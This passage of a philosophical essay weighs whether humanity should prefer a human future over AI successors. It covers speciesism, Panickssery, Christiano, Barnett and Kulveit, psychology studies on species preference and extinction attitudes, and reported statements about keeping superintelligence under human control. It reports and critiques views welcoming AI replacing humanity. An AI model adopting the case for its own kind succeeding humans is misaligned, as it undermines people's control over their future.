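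Wanting a human future could justify not making any more of these machines, or limiting how often they copy themselves. People are free to have children, but they can't have a million in an afternoon and outvote a city, as machines that copy themselves might. It could also justify reserving some decisions for humans, at least for a while, though this would become harder to defend over time. A machine that had worked in the same hospital for thirty years could complain, like an alien whose family had lived here for three generations, that we were treating a member of our own society as an outsider.

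We could owe a machine good treatment without owing it control of the future, just as you might owe a guest a bed for the night but not your house. The AI researcher Paul Christiano separates these questions in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He asks which AIs would be good successors, meaning that it would be reasonable to hand them the universe. Christiano notes that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks they are picturing AIs as our children, when it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies. People imagine machines spreading through the universe and making strange art, but they could equally well imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through it in pursuit of something like profit.

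One of Panickssery's readers suggests giving people who want ordinary human lives everything within a billion light years and giving people with impartial values the rest of the universe. Another reader estimates that we could never reach anything more than about ten billion light years away. If so, the human region would have a tenth of the radius of the reachable universe and about a thousandth of its volume, and few people who want a human future have plans for the rest.

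But a border can't settle every disagreement. As another reader observes, filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for filling another with factory farms. If people in the human region kept conscious machines as slaves, that would be wrong however small the region was.

### What has to continue?

Another reader asked Panickssery whether by her "kind" she meant DNA or a shared culture, and whether she would mind if her grandchildren adopted an intelligent, friendly alien. He added that if she accepts that her grandchildren will replace her, she is a successionist too, and they disagree only about which successors are acceptable. That doesn't follow, because a woman who leaves her house to her daughter hasn't agreed to leave it to whoever wants it. But his question about what "kind" means is fair, and the answer could be genes, descent, culture or values.

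Slow biological change is the easiest kind to accept. Panickssery would allow humanity to improve very gradually if each generation came from the one before and approved of the next. She compares this to our evolution from apes, and contrasts it with a story about chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She objects that the llamas aren't descended from the chimps and don't have their consent. Her objection can't be about preserving genes, because the chimps' genes would change enormously over a long enough time even without the llamas.

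Values wouldn't last much better than genes. If each generation kept 95 percent of the values of the one before, only about 8 percent would remain after fifty generations, or roughly 1,400 years (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). The economist Robin Hanson argues that our biological descendants will probably have values we would find strange, just as ours would have shocked our ancestors. He also argues that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, and he regards AIs as descendants too. He can therefore ask why we should reject machines that share 8 percent of our values if we can accept human descendants who share no more.

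Panickssery answers that each generation must approve of the next. But the first generation might still be horrified by the fiftieth. One reader writes that in 2010 he spent months fighting changes in himself that he now fully endorses. Still, gradual descent gives people some influence. Parents argue with their children, and the children can turn back if they dislike where they are heading. We would have much less influence over minds that arrived all at once and thought far faster than we do.

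Alexander doesn't require shared values either. He imagines successors whose hopes differ from ours but are still recognisable as hopes. Carlsmith gives a further reason not to insist on shared values, since even a future run by other humans might fail that test. He argues that if small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, we should also be afraid of other people, who might end up wanting very different things if they reflected for long enough.

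Uploaded minds, like the copied brains that Mogensen imagines, are harder to classify. They would have no living cells, but they would remember their childhoods, speak our languages and love the same people. Some readers asked Panickssery why she would accept slow evolution but not a much faster simulation of it. She replied that she might accept a simulation if the uploads really were her and her family, living lives as real as their present ones. Every generation would have to live its life in full, because she values her children for themselves and not just as a way to get grandchildren. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but she thinks she might if she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

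According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, uploads would be so different from us that we would call them a new species. They wouldn't age, and they could share memories so easily that everyone might merge into a single mind. Someone who wants friendship to continue should worry more about the merging than about what the species is called, since friendship takes at least two people. Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals. So uploading might preserve human life at first but later end it through changes that nobody intended when they uploaded.

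If unrelated minds suddenly replaced us, our genes and line of descent would both end. Some of our culture might survive, as the researcher at the symposium hoped. Culture can pass to outsiders, and a pianist in Seoul can carry on a Viennese tradition without Viennese ancestors. But she does this by playing the music, and storing the scores would not be enough. An AI could know every wedding speech and still have no use for weddings. Alexander suspects that our love of music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and that much art may come from a desire to impress one another. AIs built for a single purpose might lack both that love and that desire.

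He still thinks a future without humans could be "basically fine". In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out. The AIs' art means no more to us than *Ulysses* would to a caveman, but it is still art. He hopes that any successors would be conscious, separate individuals who care about art, science and philosophy, but he doesn't require them to descend from us. Panickssery wants them to, if we have any choice. The writer Erik Hoel, whom one of her readers quotes, wants a future of "humans with their ten fingers and ten toes", which would seem to exclude even uploads.

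Descent fits Panickssery's preference best, but it may not exclude machines forever. Most people think an adopted child belongs to the family as much as any other. If a couple raised a conscious machine from its first words, they might come to see it as their child and its creations as their grandchildren. Someone who values descent because of what parents and children mean to each other would have trouble explaining why the couple was wrong.

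### The aims of AI companies

AI companies now say they want people to stay in charge. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. Altman wrote that he loves technology, "but I love people more". Like Panickssery, he stated a preference without claiming that people are better than machines. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft has said it wants to build "humanist superintelligence" to serve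 people.

Altman used to describe the future differently. The Nation quotes a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that humans could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. A year earlier he had said he would love to have his brain uploaded. He could consistently hold both views if an uploaded Altman would still be a person, but then people could remain in control of a world with no living human bodies. Altman also says that the limits on AI can rise as human capabilities grow. Anyone applying that rule would have to decide whether uploads count as people, because if they do, faster uploads would raise the limits.

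## Whom do people favour, and how do they judge human extinction?

Panickssery assumes that other people also want their own species to exist, and many philosophers assume that nearly everyone puts humans before animals. Psychologists were slow to test these assumptions. In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, Caviola counted fewer than 30 papers on speciesism and human-animal relations in seventy years of psychology journals, compared with almost 3,000 on racism.

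### A scale for speciesism

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, measured how speciesist people are. After consulting Singer, Horta and others, they asked 1,108 Americans how far they agreed with 27 statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". They kept six statements that together measured a single attitude, and used them to score people's speciesism from 1 to 7. The average was 3.64, a little below the midpoint. When another 333 people took the test twice, four weeks apart, their two scores had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

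The researchers then gave the scale to 242 Americans along with standard tests of other attitudes. People with high speciesism scores tended to score higher on racism (0.32), sexism (0.41) and homophobia (0.17). They also tended to have less empathy (−0.46) and to be more willing to accept that some groups should dominate others (0.42), which psychologists call social dominance orientation. When the researchers controlled for this attitude, the link with sexism remained statistically significant, but the links with racism and homophobia did not.

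They conclude that speciesism is a prejudice like the others. Caviola calls the research "purely descriptive", but adds that if we think racism is wrong, its connection with speciesism might make us question speciesism too. Some readers of his post objected to that step, and they had a point, because a correlation shows which attitudes tend to occur in the same people, not whether either attitude is justified. Suppose researchers found that people who feel strongly that parents should put their own children first are also more racist than average, because strong loyalties of all kinds go together. That wouldn't show that parents should treat their children like strangers. Likewise, Singer's argument against speciesism would be just as strong if speciesists had turned out to be unusually free of racism.

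The correlations are also modest. A correlation of 0.32 between racism and speciesism means that differences in one account for about a tenth of the differences in the other (0.32² ≈ 0.10), so many people who put humans first aren't especially racist. Calling speciesism a prejudice also doesn't show that it is unjustified, because the researchers count any attitude that implies some negativity towards members of a group as prejudice, even if the group deserves it, as with distrust of convicted fraudsters.

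In one experiment the pattern partly reversed. The researchers asked 99 students at a British university to give feedback either to a charity for homeless people or to one seeking legal rights for chimpanzees. The 33 who chose the chimpanzees had lower speciesism scores, as expected, but they also had less empathy and accepted group dominance more readily than the 66 who chose the homeless. The researchers warn against relying heavily on the dominance scores, which were unevenly distributed, and suggest that homelessness may arouse more empathy. But anyone who distrusts a view because of its holders' other attitudes would have to count this result against helping chimpanzees.

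The scale mainly concerns the claim that human interests outweigh equal animal interests. It can't distinguish people who think humans count for more from people who are loyal to their own kind, and it doesn't cover whether humanity should survive. A correlation between this scale and racism is therefore no evidence about people like Frick, who value humanity's existence, or about the cellist who wants string quartets to continue.

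### Humans and chimpanzees with equal minds

Caviola and colleagues also asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between pairs of charities, and donated real money in proportion. Each charity could spare one individual a day of suffering for $10, so the interests at stake were roughly equal. On average, people gave 72 points to severely mentally disabled humans and 28 to chimpanzees, although they believed the chimpanzees were more intelligent and at least as capable of suffering. A preference for more intelligent beings therefore can't explain the result. Familiarity might explain some of it, since the same people gave 69 points to dogs and 31 to pigs, and neither is their own species. However, they also thought dogs were somewhat more intelligent and more capable of suffering than pigs.

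*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments with 2,217 Americans that tried to remove differences in mental ability. In the first, 250 people read about cognitively impaired humans and trained chimpanzees with the same mental abilities and capacity for pain. The researchers left out anyone who still rated the chimpanzees' minds lower. The participants then said who should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine. When a human and a chimpanzee both had the higher of two levels of ability, 78 percent chose the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher level and the human the lower, 66 percent still chose the human and 14 percent chose the chimpanzee.

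In a second experiment, 253 people considered a scenario in which scientists had given some chimpanzees human or even superhuman minds. When the choice was between a human and a chimpanzee with a more advanced mind, 53 percent chose the human and 29 percent the chimpanzee, while the rest thought either choice equally right. So mental ability makes a difference, but for most people it doesn't outweigh species. It also matters more among animals than among humans. When both patients were chimpanzees, 62 percent favoured the one with the more advanced mind, compared with 51 percent when both were human. People seem closer to personism when they think about animals than when they think about other humans.

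These choices were about saving lives, and a human may have more to lose than a chimpanzee with the same mind, for example because chimpanzees die younger. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, give a further reason not to generalise from killing to pain. In three studies with 472 people, participants thought it worse to torture an animal than to kill it, but with human victims the difference shrank or reversed. Species had a large effect on how much weight people gave to lives, but a smaller effect on their judgments about suffering once the researchers allowed for the sort of mind people thought each creature had. Experiments with life-saving medicine may therefore exaggerate how far people discount an animal's pain.

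Some of the preference for humans may not come from weighing interests. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more protection than animals even when the humans can't suffer and arguably no longer have any interests. Someone who refuses to harm a permanently unconscious man isn't giving his pain more weight than a pig's, since he feels none. Her attitude is closer to Leo XIV's account of dignity, or to Diamond's account of what we learn a human being is.

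Another experiment in *Humans first* used the Atlans, the imaginary aliens that Jaquet cites against Kagan's claim that most people are not speciesists. The researchers told some of the 559 participants that typical Atlans had minds like ours, and told others that they had much simpler minds. Each group then considered both clever and mentally disabled Atlans. If people judged individuals by what is typical of their kind, as natural law philosophers do, they should have treated a disabled Atlan from the clever species better than an equally simple Atlan from the simple species. But what was typical of the species made no significant difference. About 55 percent put humans ahead of Atlans from the clever species, and 60 percent did so for the simple one. Natural law philosophers may still be right about moral status, but they don't seem to describe how most people come to prefer humans.

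### Whom should an alien save?

To tell absolute speciesists from indexical ones, Caviola and colleagues varied the rescuer's species. They asked 214 people about humans, Atlans and a second alien species, the Bredlans, all equally intelligent. Some participants judged what a human rescuer should do, and others what an Atlan should do:

| Who needs saving | Rescuer | Save the first | Toss a coin | Save the second |
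|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Atlan | Human | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Human or Atlan | Atlan | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| Human or Bredlan | Human | 48% | 51% | 1% |
| Human or Bredlan | Atlan | 18% | 72% | 10% |

The best test of absolute speciesism is the case in which an Atlan, who has no loyalty to either, must choose between saving a human and saving a Bredlan. An absolute speciesist should tell the Atlan to save the human, but only 18 percent of participants did. This also makes it unlikely that people favoured humans because they thought a human had more to lose than an alien, since that would give an Atlan the same reason to save the human.

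Loyalty to one's own species explains more of the answers, but not all of them. If people applied it evenly, they would support an Atlan who saves an Atlan as often as a human who saves a human, but 40 percent supported the Atlan and 56 percent supported the human. Different people judged the two rescuers, so we can't say how many individuals were inconsistent. Religious people were no more likely than others to put humans first in every case, although the researchers had expected them to be.

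The results were less even-handed with animals. In a version with 394 people, the rescuer had food for either humans or chimpanzees of similar ability, and participants had to pick one group. 79 percent said a human rescuer should feed the humans, while 60 percent said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees.

People also seem to value a creature less because it is an animal, and not only because it isn't human. In the last experiment, with 249 people, 57 percent would harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35 percent would harm an Atlan. The participants thought that typical Atlans and typical monkeys had similar mental abilities, and neither belongs to our species. So people's treatment of animals may come partly from a low opinion of animals, which they could give up while keeping a high opinion of humans.

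### What children choose

Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 622 people (adults and children aged five to nine) who should be saved in dilemmas between one or more humans and one or more dogs or pigs. Children put humans first less often than adults did. They often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less than dogs.

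In the second study, the researchers asked what someone "who always does the right thing" would choose. Children favoured humans somewhat more when asked this, though still less than adults did, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Some may have known what adults would say without agreeing with them. The researchers suggest that we learn from our culture to see humans as superior. This fits Diamond's view that children learn the difference between people and animals from customs such as eating meat. But the children's answers don't show what people would think without culture. A child who loves the family dog has also learned from her culture, and the lower value she puts on pigs suggests that familiarity or affection affects her choice. She may also understand less than an adult about what a person loses by dying.

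In *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) found that participants put humans ahead of animals more strongly when asked to deliberate than when asked to think emotionally, so the preference for humans is not just a gut feeling that people drop on reflection. Thinking emotionally also made participants favour dogs over other animals more. When they deliberated, they gave dogs, chimpanzees, elephants and pigs roughly the same moral status, below humans.

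### Parfit's three outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would find the step from peace to near-extinction worse than the step from near-extinction to extinction. They replaced Parfit's wars with unspecified catastrophes, and had the smaller one kill 80 percent of people instead of 99 percent so that recovery would seem plausible. They counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent.

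Other participants read a changed version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded people that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth promised survivors a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The main samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. The researchers also asked 71 people who regarded preventing such disasters as the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst:

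| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. But in the basic version, people have to value humanity's survival very highly to judge the second loss worse, so the low figures don't show that they care little about it. In a world of eight billion, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people, and extinction kills the other 1.6 billion. Someone who counts every death equally will judge the second loss worse only if she thinks the end of humanity, apart from the deaths involved, is worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. If she thought it was as bad as a billion deaths, she would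 still be in the majority.

The zebra results support this reading. People were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, though hardly anyone values zebras more than humanity. They probably thought less about the individual deaths and more about losing the species. This suggests that many people do give a species final value, but attend to the victims first when billions of humans are dying. Nobody is killed in the scenario where humans become sterile, but it had a clear effect only in Britain, and the American result was not quite statistically significant.

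The promise of a very good future had the largest effect, as we would expect if people saw humanity as a carrier of happiness. But that promise would also move someone like Frick, who might think that humanity would better realise its capacities in such a future. People given the same version also read that extinction would mean the loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", which would matter to the cellist. To separate these views, a study would have to describe cases in which another species has the very good future or preserves the knowledge and culture.

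People who did better on a test of whether they check their first answer to a puzzle were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people towards this view. This link needs the same caution as the one between speciesism and racism, because careful thinkers may differ from others in many ways, and a view isn't correct just because they hold it. The reminder about the long term is better evidence that people had overlooked something, because it changed what they were considering. But it mentioned only one side of the question, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about how to answer.

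### How bad, and how urgent?

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it would be bad if humanity died out within a century. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69 and 66 percent said it would be bad, and 7 percent of each said it would be good. Among 143 people in China, 70 percent said it would be bad and 9 percent said it would be good. The rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter of each sample, said it would be neither.

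Of the reasons for thinking extinction bad, the Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. On average, people still thought extinction would be bad if nobody suffered, though less so, which counts against the idea that most people object only to the way humanity would end. But when they first answered, most had pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone painfully. The main question also specified only that no human being would ever live again, so people could have answered "bad" whether or not they would accept happy machines as successors.

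People can value humanity's survival without putting it before everything else. When researchers asked Americans about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When they asked a different group to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and thought it would have to reach 30 percent to become the top priority. In another experiment, the researchers first asked half of 1,000 Americans about a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the typical threshold for making extinction the top priority from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it didn't change how people ranked extinction against other problems. People don't seem to set their priorities by multiplying probabilities by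 stakes, which is how Barnett's opponents argue for delaying AI.

People who share this concern for survival may still reach opposite conclusions about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about the dangers of AI. Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatens human existence mostly disagreed about what will happen and why. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the risks are manageable and Yampolskiy doesn't think anyone can control superintelligence for ever. Podcast guests are not a cross-section of the public, and we can't infer from the two men's shared wish to avoid extinction what either would think of peaceful succession.

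### Robots that pass for human

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, come closer to asking how people would treat humanlike machines. In one of their six experiments, 301 people saw a pharmacy employee. Some saw a photograph of a woman, some saw the same photograph but read that she was an advanced robot, and others saw an actual robot. Asked how comfortable they would feel shopping there, on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave average ratings of 9.1 for the woman, 5.4 for the supposed robot and 3.9 for the real one. They rated the woman 8.6 for having consciousness and a soul, and the supposed robot 1.7.

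The researchers call this speciesism because people denied a mind to something that seemed exactly like a human, but the participants may have doubted that a machine could be conscious. In another experiment, 201 people judged an employee in a health shop who they believed was either human or a robot. They rated the human higher, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how alive and how conscious people thought the employee was. People linked being conscious with being biological, so the result doesn't separate a preference for minds from a preference for living things.

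An experiment with 200 people separates them better. Half watched a professor argue that robots could have conscious minds, and half watched one argue that they couldn't. Then everyone saw the same robot. Those who had heard that robots could be conscious were more comfortable with the idea of shopping where it worked (5.1 against 3.9) and more interested in having it as a companion (3.5 against 1.9). The robot was no more human for one group than for the other, so at least part of people's discomfort comes from doubts about its mind.

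People may also doubt a robot's mind because it suits them. In the final experiment, describing robots as workers in dangerous places made participants less willing to believe that the robots could understand being harmed, and less concerned about them. Other psychologists have found that people play down the suffering of animals they eat. This matters for how we treat machines that might be conscious, but it is less relevant to succession, because someone who would happily buy medicine from a conscious robot might still want humans to inherit the Earth.

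## What changes in the debate when a preference for humanity is classed as a bias?

The best-known charge of speciesism in the dispute over AI is Google co-founder Larry Page's reported charge against Elon Musk. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises the account in Walter Isaacson's book about Musk, which sets the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. In that account, Musk argued that without safeguards machines might replace humans entirely, and Page asked why it would matter if machines became more intelligent than people. Musk said that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light that nobody should snuff out. Page then called him a "specist", and Musk replied that he was pro-human.

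Musk told the story again in court on 28 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him that name. Both accounts rely mainly on Musk's version, and neither quotes Page. The story also suited Musk's case, since he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning the purpose he had helped found it to serve. Page may have been joking, or he may have had an argument that Musk left out.

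If the exchange went roughly as Musk says, the word "speciesist" didn't obviously fit the reason he had just given. Someone who values consciousness may fear for humanity because she doubts that machines would be conscious, and she can do so without discounting anyone's interests. Page could have asked whether Musk would accept successors who certainly were conscious. Instead he called Musk a speciesist and Musk more or less agreed, so neither had to answer the other's question.

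### Settling the question by definition

Someone might argue against Musk like this:

1. Musk favours humans because they are human, which is speciesism.
2. Speciesism is unjustified.
3. So Musk's preference is unjustified.

The argument works only if "speciesism" means the same thing throughout. If it means giving any extra weight to one species, the word may apply to Musk, but somebody still has to show that giving this weight is wrong. If it means giving *unjustified* extra weight, nobody can call Musk a speciesist without first showing that his preference is unjustified, which was the point in dispute. The argument seems to prove something only when a speaker applies the word in its neutral sense and then condemns Musk in the loaded one. Listeners may make this switch themselves. Rossi describes the belief that speciesism is just like racism as close to an article of faith in applied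 ethics, and anyone who shares it will hear an accusation even in a neutral description.

Horta builds "unjustified" into his definition of speciesism, but he doesn't use the definition to argue that favouring humans is wrong. He accepts that if humans' interests deserve more weight, then giving them more weight isn't speciesist, just as it isn't sexist to offer gynaecological care only to women. On his definition, we have to settle whether the preference is justified before we can call it speciesist.

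Jaquet's *Is Speciesism Wrong by Definition?* argues against Horta's definition of speciesism, which makes it unjustified by definition. Jaquet compares this to the law of murder. Murder is illegal by definition, so nobody can sensibly debate whether it is legal, and on Horta's view nobody can sensibly debate whether speciesism is justified. But lawyers still argue about whether a particular killing was murder, and philosophers who adopt Horta's definition will still have to argue about whether a particular preference is speciesist.

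The neutral definition makes it easier to divide the work between psychologists and philosophers. Jaquet points out that animal ethicists commonly believe both that our world is speciesist and that speciesism is immoral. Under the neutral definition, psychologists can find out whether people favour humans while philosophers ask whether they should. Under Horta's definition, a psychologist couldn't report that most people are speciesists without first settling the moral question.

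Horta also rejects a narrower definition that covers only people who appeal solely to species. A member of the Ku Klux Klan might say that he treats Black people worse because they come second in God's plan, and we would still call him a racist. So Horta counts any unjustified worse treatment of those outside a species as speciesism, whatever reason people give for it. This is sensible, but it makes the word harder to apply to disputes about AI. Suppose a woman gives machines no moral weight because she doubts that they feel anything. On Horta's definition, whether she is a speciesist depends on whether her doubt justifies this, so a critic has to know a lot about machine minds before accusing her.

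### Who has to produce the evidence?

Calling a view speciesist can also change who has to defend their position. When Barnett argued that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a speciesist assumption, one reader objected that Barnett himself was making a strong claim without evidence, that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. The reader said he couldn't shift the burden of proof to his opponents by calling them speciesists. Barnett answered that our ignorance is symmetric, since an AI civilisation might turn out far better or far worse than ours. He asked what, other than bias, could justify assuming it would be worse, and recommended suspending judgment until we know more.

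Barnett is right that his opponents can't simply treat pessimism as the default. But if we know as little as he says, we can't conclude that only bias could make someone pessimistic. A cautious person might give a low estimate for any civilisation nobody has observed, including one of friendly aliens or genetically altered humans.

Symmetric ignorance about the value of human and AI futures doesn't settle which we should prefer, either. Suppose an AI future is equally likely to be worth ten times as much as a human future or a tenth as much. If we count the human future as 100 units, the AI future is worth either 1,000 or 10, which averages 505, so we should prefer the AI future. But if we count the AI future as 100 units, the human future is worth either 10 or 1,000, which also averages 505, so we should prefer the human future. Both calculations start from the same ignorance and treat the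 two sides alike. To choose between them, we would need a fixed measure of value, which requires the kind of knowledge Barnett says we lack.

Barnett also takes the shortage of detailed impartial arguments for delay as a sign that support for delay comes from an attachment to the species. The shortage could also arise because people leave out premises that seem obvious to them, or have never noticed that they need one.

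Barnett's challenge is fair when he addresses it to people who say they are impartial utilitarians, and he can make it without mentioning bias, since he is only asking them to be consistent. It has less force against the reader who objected to his post and said openly that they valued human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Calling this preference speciesist repeats what the reader has admitted, and Barnett would still have to show what is wrong with it.

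### Explaining a belief by its causes

A critic who can't refute a belief may instead offer a debunking argument, which is an argument that the belief is unjustified because of what causes people to hold it. Suppose you discovered that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because someone gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief is true, but you should stop relying on it until you find some evidence. In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet claims that eating meat affects our beliefs about animals much as the pill affects your belief about Waterloo.

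Most people who eat meat also think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, and they know at some level that their meals cause such harm. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. They call the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs cognitive dissonance. Some smokers get rid of a similar discomfort by deciding that the evidence against smoking is weak, and meat-eaters can get rid of theirs by deciding that animals matter much less than people.

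Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this in three online studies. They first asked people how often they ate meat, so that it would be on their minds. Some participants then read about the harm that meat does to animals, while others read about something less troubling, such as the health benefits of eating less meat or how farmers grow grain. Everyone then rated nine statements about the priority of humans over animals on a scale from 1 to 6. Meat-eaters who had just read about the harm to animals agreed more strongly that humans come first.

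In *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, Hill and Bertrand (2020) report that these readers averaged between about 3.8 and 4.2, and the other meat-eaters between about 3.6 and 3.8. They accept that dissonance strengthens speciesist beliefs, but deny that the studies show it is the main cause. They imagine a similar survey about race in the United States before the Civil War, in which slave owners who read a moral argument against slavery score 5 for racism, other slave owners score 4, and people without slaves score 2. We wouldn't conclude that owning slaves was the main cause of racism, because even a score of 2 suggests some racism in people who had no slaves to feel guilty about. The 81 vegetarians in Jaquet's studies also scored around 2.

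Jaquet could say that people rarely choose the lowest number on a scale, so a 2 may mean complete disagreement. Hill and Bertrand reply that in that case we can't tell from the studies whether vegetarians are slightly speciesist or not speciesist at all. Jaquet also argues that all the meat-eaters felt some dissonance before they read anything, and that the passage about harm merely increased it. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how much of their speciesism this dissonance explains. People who ate meat more often were only slightly more speciesist, with a correlation of 0.17. The vegetarians may also have given up meat because they already cared about animals.

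Better evidence comes from an experiment that Jaquet cites, in which Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan told people how intelligent certain animals were. People gave tapirs a higher moral standing after learning that they were clever. Learning the same about pigs made no difference, although the participants agreed in general that intelligence matters. It is hard to see a good reason for treating the two animals differently, though doing so is convenient for people who eat pigs.

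People who eat pigs have good grounds to distrust their own opinions about pigs. But an interest in eating animals doesn't explain why more than half the participants in Caviola's experiments thought a human rescuer should save a human before an Atlan, an imaginary alien that nobody eats. Nor does it explain why Diamond, a vegetarian, defends Williams. Someone could reply that a habit of discounting animals spreads to everything that isn't human, but that would need separate evidence.

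In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet proposes another cause that might cover aliens too. He thinks our ancestors evolved a habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them", and came to count animals as "them". As the philosopher Pablo Magaña explains in *Especismo*, evolution spreads beliefs that help creatures survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs are true. Magaña adds that culture may also explain a good deal of the preference for humans, since children put humans first less than adults do. A bigger worry is that natural selection presumably also made parents love their own children more than other people's. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a loyalty, it would discredit that one too, yet Jaquet himself accepts that parents have special duties.

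### The same treatment for successionists

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a similar explanation of the opposing view. Kulveit thinks that ideas often spread because they relieve tension, and that AI produces a lot of it. People who build AI know the arguments that it might kill everyone, but they want to see themselves as good. Many people also find it sad to think of becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, want to be on the winning side, and are used to believing that technology makes life better. Successionism removes all of this discomfort at once, because builders who accept it can believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

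Kulveit says that the advice not to be "speciesist" draws its appeal from campaigns against racism and makes defending humanity look like bigotry. Many people in the West grew up admiring civil-rights leaders, so they don't want to resemble the people who opposed them.

Jaquet's and Kulveit's arguments have the same form, so they should meet the same standard. Each has to show that discomfort causes the belief and doesn't just strengthen it. Jaquet has some evidence for this, though not enough, and Kulveit has hardly any. He quotes Sutton, Faggella and others, but quotations don't show why people hold their beliefs. He does predict that the tension will be strongest among those closest to AI development, which could be tested with Jaquet's method. Half of a group of AI engineers would read about the risk of extinction and half about the electricity that AI uses, and then all would say how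 they felt about machines replacing humanity. If those who had read about extinction became *more* favourable, and a group of accountants didn't, Kulveit would have a result like Jaquet's.

Jaquet and Kulveit also have to show that the discomfort doesn't lead people to the belief through good reasoning. Guilt might prompt a meat-eater to think about animals for the first time and conclude that they matter less than humans. Jaquet finds this unlikely, because the same guilt leads meat-eaters to deny that animals feel pain, which they can hardly have concluded by thinking carefully. Kulveit has no comparable evidence to rule out that an engineer who is frightened of what he is building might read Shiller and be convinced for good reasons.

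Finally, the believer must have no independent support for the belief. Jaquet grants that philosophers have defended speciesism with arguments, but thinks we accept their premises only because we like the conclusion. This may be true of some premises, such as the claim that everybody should favour their own species. It is less convincing about loyalty in general, which people value in families and friendships that have nothing to do with meat. Shiller starts from the claim that welfare matters equally whoever has it, which people also believed long before anyone worried about AI. One of Kulveit's readers instead favoured powerful AI because humans may well destroy themselves without it, and the AI would at least survive. The reader also said they didn't work in AI and so had none of the temptations that Kulveit describes.

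Anyone who calls a view biased must also be willing to look for bias in their own. Hill and Bertrand suggest that vegetarians might exaggerate how much animals matter in order to feel that giving up meat was worthwhile. Magaña suspects that most researchers who study speciesism oppose it, which could explain why they have mainly found biases in people who favour humans. Kulveit advises his readers to be suspicious of any view in which they are the heroes, but the same suspicion applies to people who think they are saving humanity from extinction.

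The causes of a belief still matter. The pig experiment gives meat-eaters a reason to be less confident in their view, and an engineer with shares in an AI company should think twice before deciding that it would be fine for AI to replace us. But a cause that only partly explains a belief justifies only a partial loss of confidence in it. Kulveit seems to recognise this. He says he won't examine whether successionism is true, but he also calls it "both false and dangerous" and supports that with separate arguments in an appendix. One is that successionists defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then write as if they had shown that whatever we are likely to get will be good. That objection doesn't depend on how successionists feel about AI.

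### Scoring machines for speciesism

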